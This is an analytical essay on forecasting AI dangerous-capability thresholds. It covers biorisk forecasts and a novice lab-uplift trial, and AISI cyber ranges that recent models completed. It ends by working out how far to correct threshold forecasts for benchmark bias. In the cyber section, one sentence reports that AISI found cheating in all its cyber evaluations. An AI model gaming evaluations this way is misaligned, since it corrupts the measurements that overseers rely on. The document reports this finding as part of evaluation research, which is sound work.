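Forecasts about AI and biology include two large errors in opposite directions. In the first, most participants in the 2025 survey of biological risk expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, so most participants' forecasts were more than five and a half years too late.

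Some of this error may have come from misjudging the virologists rather than AI progress. The researchers tested the virologists only after collecting the forecasts, so participants had to guess how well the best human team would do. Anyone who overestimated the virologists would have given too late a date even with a perfect forecast of AI's score. A correction for underestimating AI progress should exclude that part of the error.

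The same participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. They thought this capability would make such an epidemic five times as likely, yet most of them had treated it as distant. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median estimate fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for genetic material.

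The second error concerns what people can do in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 worked with the internet alone and 77 also had leading AI models. Five people without AI and four with it completed all three core laboratory tasks, so AI gave no significant uplift on the trial's main measure.

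The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the medians:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
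| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. For participants with AI, the overall forecast was 1.91 too high in log-odds, nearly the same size as the first-year error on MATH (1.94) but in the opposite direction. The superforecasters came closest this time, whereas the experts had done better on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

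The trial shows that forecasters overestimated how often the novices would succeed, but it shows less clearly that they overestimated how much AI would help. Four of 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% interval for the success rate of about 1% to 13%, well below the forecast of 27%. But the overall forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by about 2.3, and Hong and colleagues' interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't exclude the uplift that forecasters expected. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

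Forecasters changed their minds after seeing the results. The median forecaster now expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Correcting these forecasts gives very different results depending on which past error is used. Adding the +1.20 average from the first-year MATH and MMLU forecasts would raise the 7% to 20%. Subtracting the first trial's error of 1.91 would lower it to 1%, but would correct twice for that error, since the forecasters had just learned about it.

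The forecasters treated laboratory uplift as a real but limited sign of danger. Learning the results lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The initial 0.3% that Parry and colleagues found was the same as the median from the earlier survey's experts, even though AI had by then matched the virologists on the written test. If these forecasters had accepted the earlier experts' reasoning and known of the test result, their estimate should have been closer to 1.5%. Some may not have known, and the two surveys defined the event slightly differently. But the comparison suggests that forecasters may not raise their estimates when AI crosses a threshold they once called important.

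### Hacking simulated networks

AI has quickly passed several cybersecurity tests, but people seem to have published few dated forecasts of those results. AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

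AISI then built harder ranges. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range in every completed run. Its network had stronger security, and AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten this range. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

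*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", which is the nearest thing to a forecast of this result. AISI knows the subject well and still underestimated progress, but nobody can calculate a correction from this because "a lot longer" could mean another six months, which would make the error small, or three years, which would make it very large.

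The AI Digest survey's forecasts don't help much either, because the question was about too low a risk level. In the winter of 2024–25, it asked whether OpenAI would report a Medium cybersecurity risk. Two years later, OpenAI rated both Astra models Critical, its highest level, and AISI considered its own results consistent with that rating. Correcting the 60% forecast for Medium can't give a date for Critical. Survey organizers could avoid this problem by asking what year a developer will reach each level, including levels that seem far off.

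The date when AI is measured as crossing a cyber threshold also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens when it measures time horizons, but allows up to 100 million on the cyber ranges. Without the lower limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI has also found that raising token limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve. A forecaster could therefore predict AI progress correctly but get the date wrong because the tester used a different token limit. Cheating can also distort the date, and AISI found it in all of its cyber evaluations.

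### Whether a benchmark bias carries over

Some of the benchmark bias likely affects threshold forecasts too. If forecasters miss new training methods, they will probably underestimate every ability those methods improve, including dangerous ones. This argument is strongest when the threshold is itself a test result, such as the success rate on eight-hour hacking challenges in METR's draft framework. A planner can correct that kind of forecast without guessing how a test score relates to danger.

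Most thresholds aren't like that, and developers declare them by judgment. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The announcement date is therefore

announcement date = capability date + delay

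where the delay is negative if the developer acts early as a precaution. Benchmark errors provide information only about the capability date. If a correction moves that date six months earlier but the developer would have declared the threshold a year in advance anyway, the corrected forecast can still be wrong in either direction, depending on which delay the forecaster had assumed.

Definitions can also change while a forecast is open. After OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the biological question to resolve as ambiguous, because the new framework tracked the risk differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the original definition. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024), an early forecast from nine people was 40%, and the forecast was later 10%. Some of those forecasters may have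 expected AI to improve quickly but doubted that the question would still count. Scoring their forecasts against a yes would make it look as if they had badly underestimated AI.

Developers also choose what to test and report. A company may delay a test to avoid a bad headline or an expensive safeguard, or announce early that a model has crossed a threshold in order to look responsible. In its Deep Research system card, OpenAI forecast that its models would soon cross the High threshold in biology. The warning was useful, but OpenAI would also decide when the threshold had been crossed, which gave its forecast an advantage that no outsider's could have.

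The largest difficulty is that AI may do well on tests before it becomes dangerous in practice, as the virology test and the novice trial suggest. Suppose someone in 2024 expected AI to match virologists on a written test in 2031 and to give novices dangerous help in the same year. AI passed the test in 2025. If the dangerous help arrives in 2029, the test forecast was six years too late and the danger forecast two years too late. Moving the danger forecast six years earlier would put it in 2025, four years too early. The forecaster underestimated both AI's progress on tests and the gap between tests and real use, and in the danger forecast these mistakes partly canceled out.

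### Leaving the forecast alone

Leaving a forecast uncorrected means applying a correction of zero, which is best only if the expected bias is zero. Doubts about whether the benchmark correction transfers to dangerous capability thresholds are a reason to apply less of it, but they don't by themselves show that the correction should be zero.

A reasonable correction depends on how likely the bias in benchmark forecasts is to carry over to threshold forecasts. Suppose that correcting fully for the benchmark errors would move a threshold date six months earlier. A planner gives a 50% chance that the threshold forecast has the same bias, a 25% chance that it has none, and a 25% chance that it errs by six months in the opposite direction, as forecasts of the novice trial might suggest. The expected bias is then 0.50 × 6 − 0.25 × 6, or 1.5 months.

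| Correction | Expected squared error from bias, in months² |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| 1.5 months | 24.8 |
| 6 months | 45.0 |

The full correction is much worse than none, even though the planner thinks the bias is twice as likely to carry over as to be reversed. The best correction is only slightly better than none, so leaving the forecast alone would do little harm. But if the planner instead saw a 90% chance that the bias carries over and a 10% chance of no bias, the best correction would be 5.4 months, and leaving the forecast alone would be a serious mistake. The disagreement is therefore about these probabilities, and there are too few direct forecasts of thresholds to settle it.

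A planner can also prepare early without believing that the forecast is biased. If each month a safeguard is late is four times as bad as each month it is early, the planner should have it ready by the 20th percentile of the forecast date, because 1/(1 + 4) is 20%. If that percentile falls in 2029, the safeguard should be ready in 2029. Any correction for bias should come before the planner chooses the percentile. Moving the median two years earlier as a precaution and then taking the 20th percentile would count the same caution twice.
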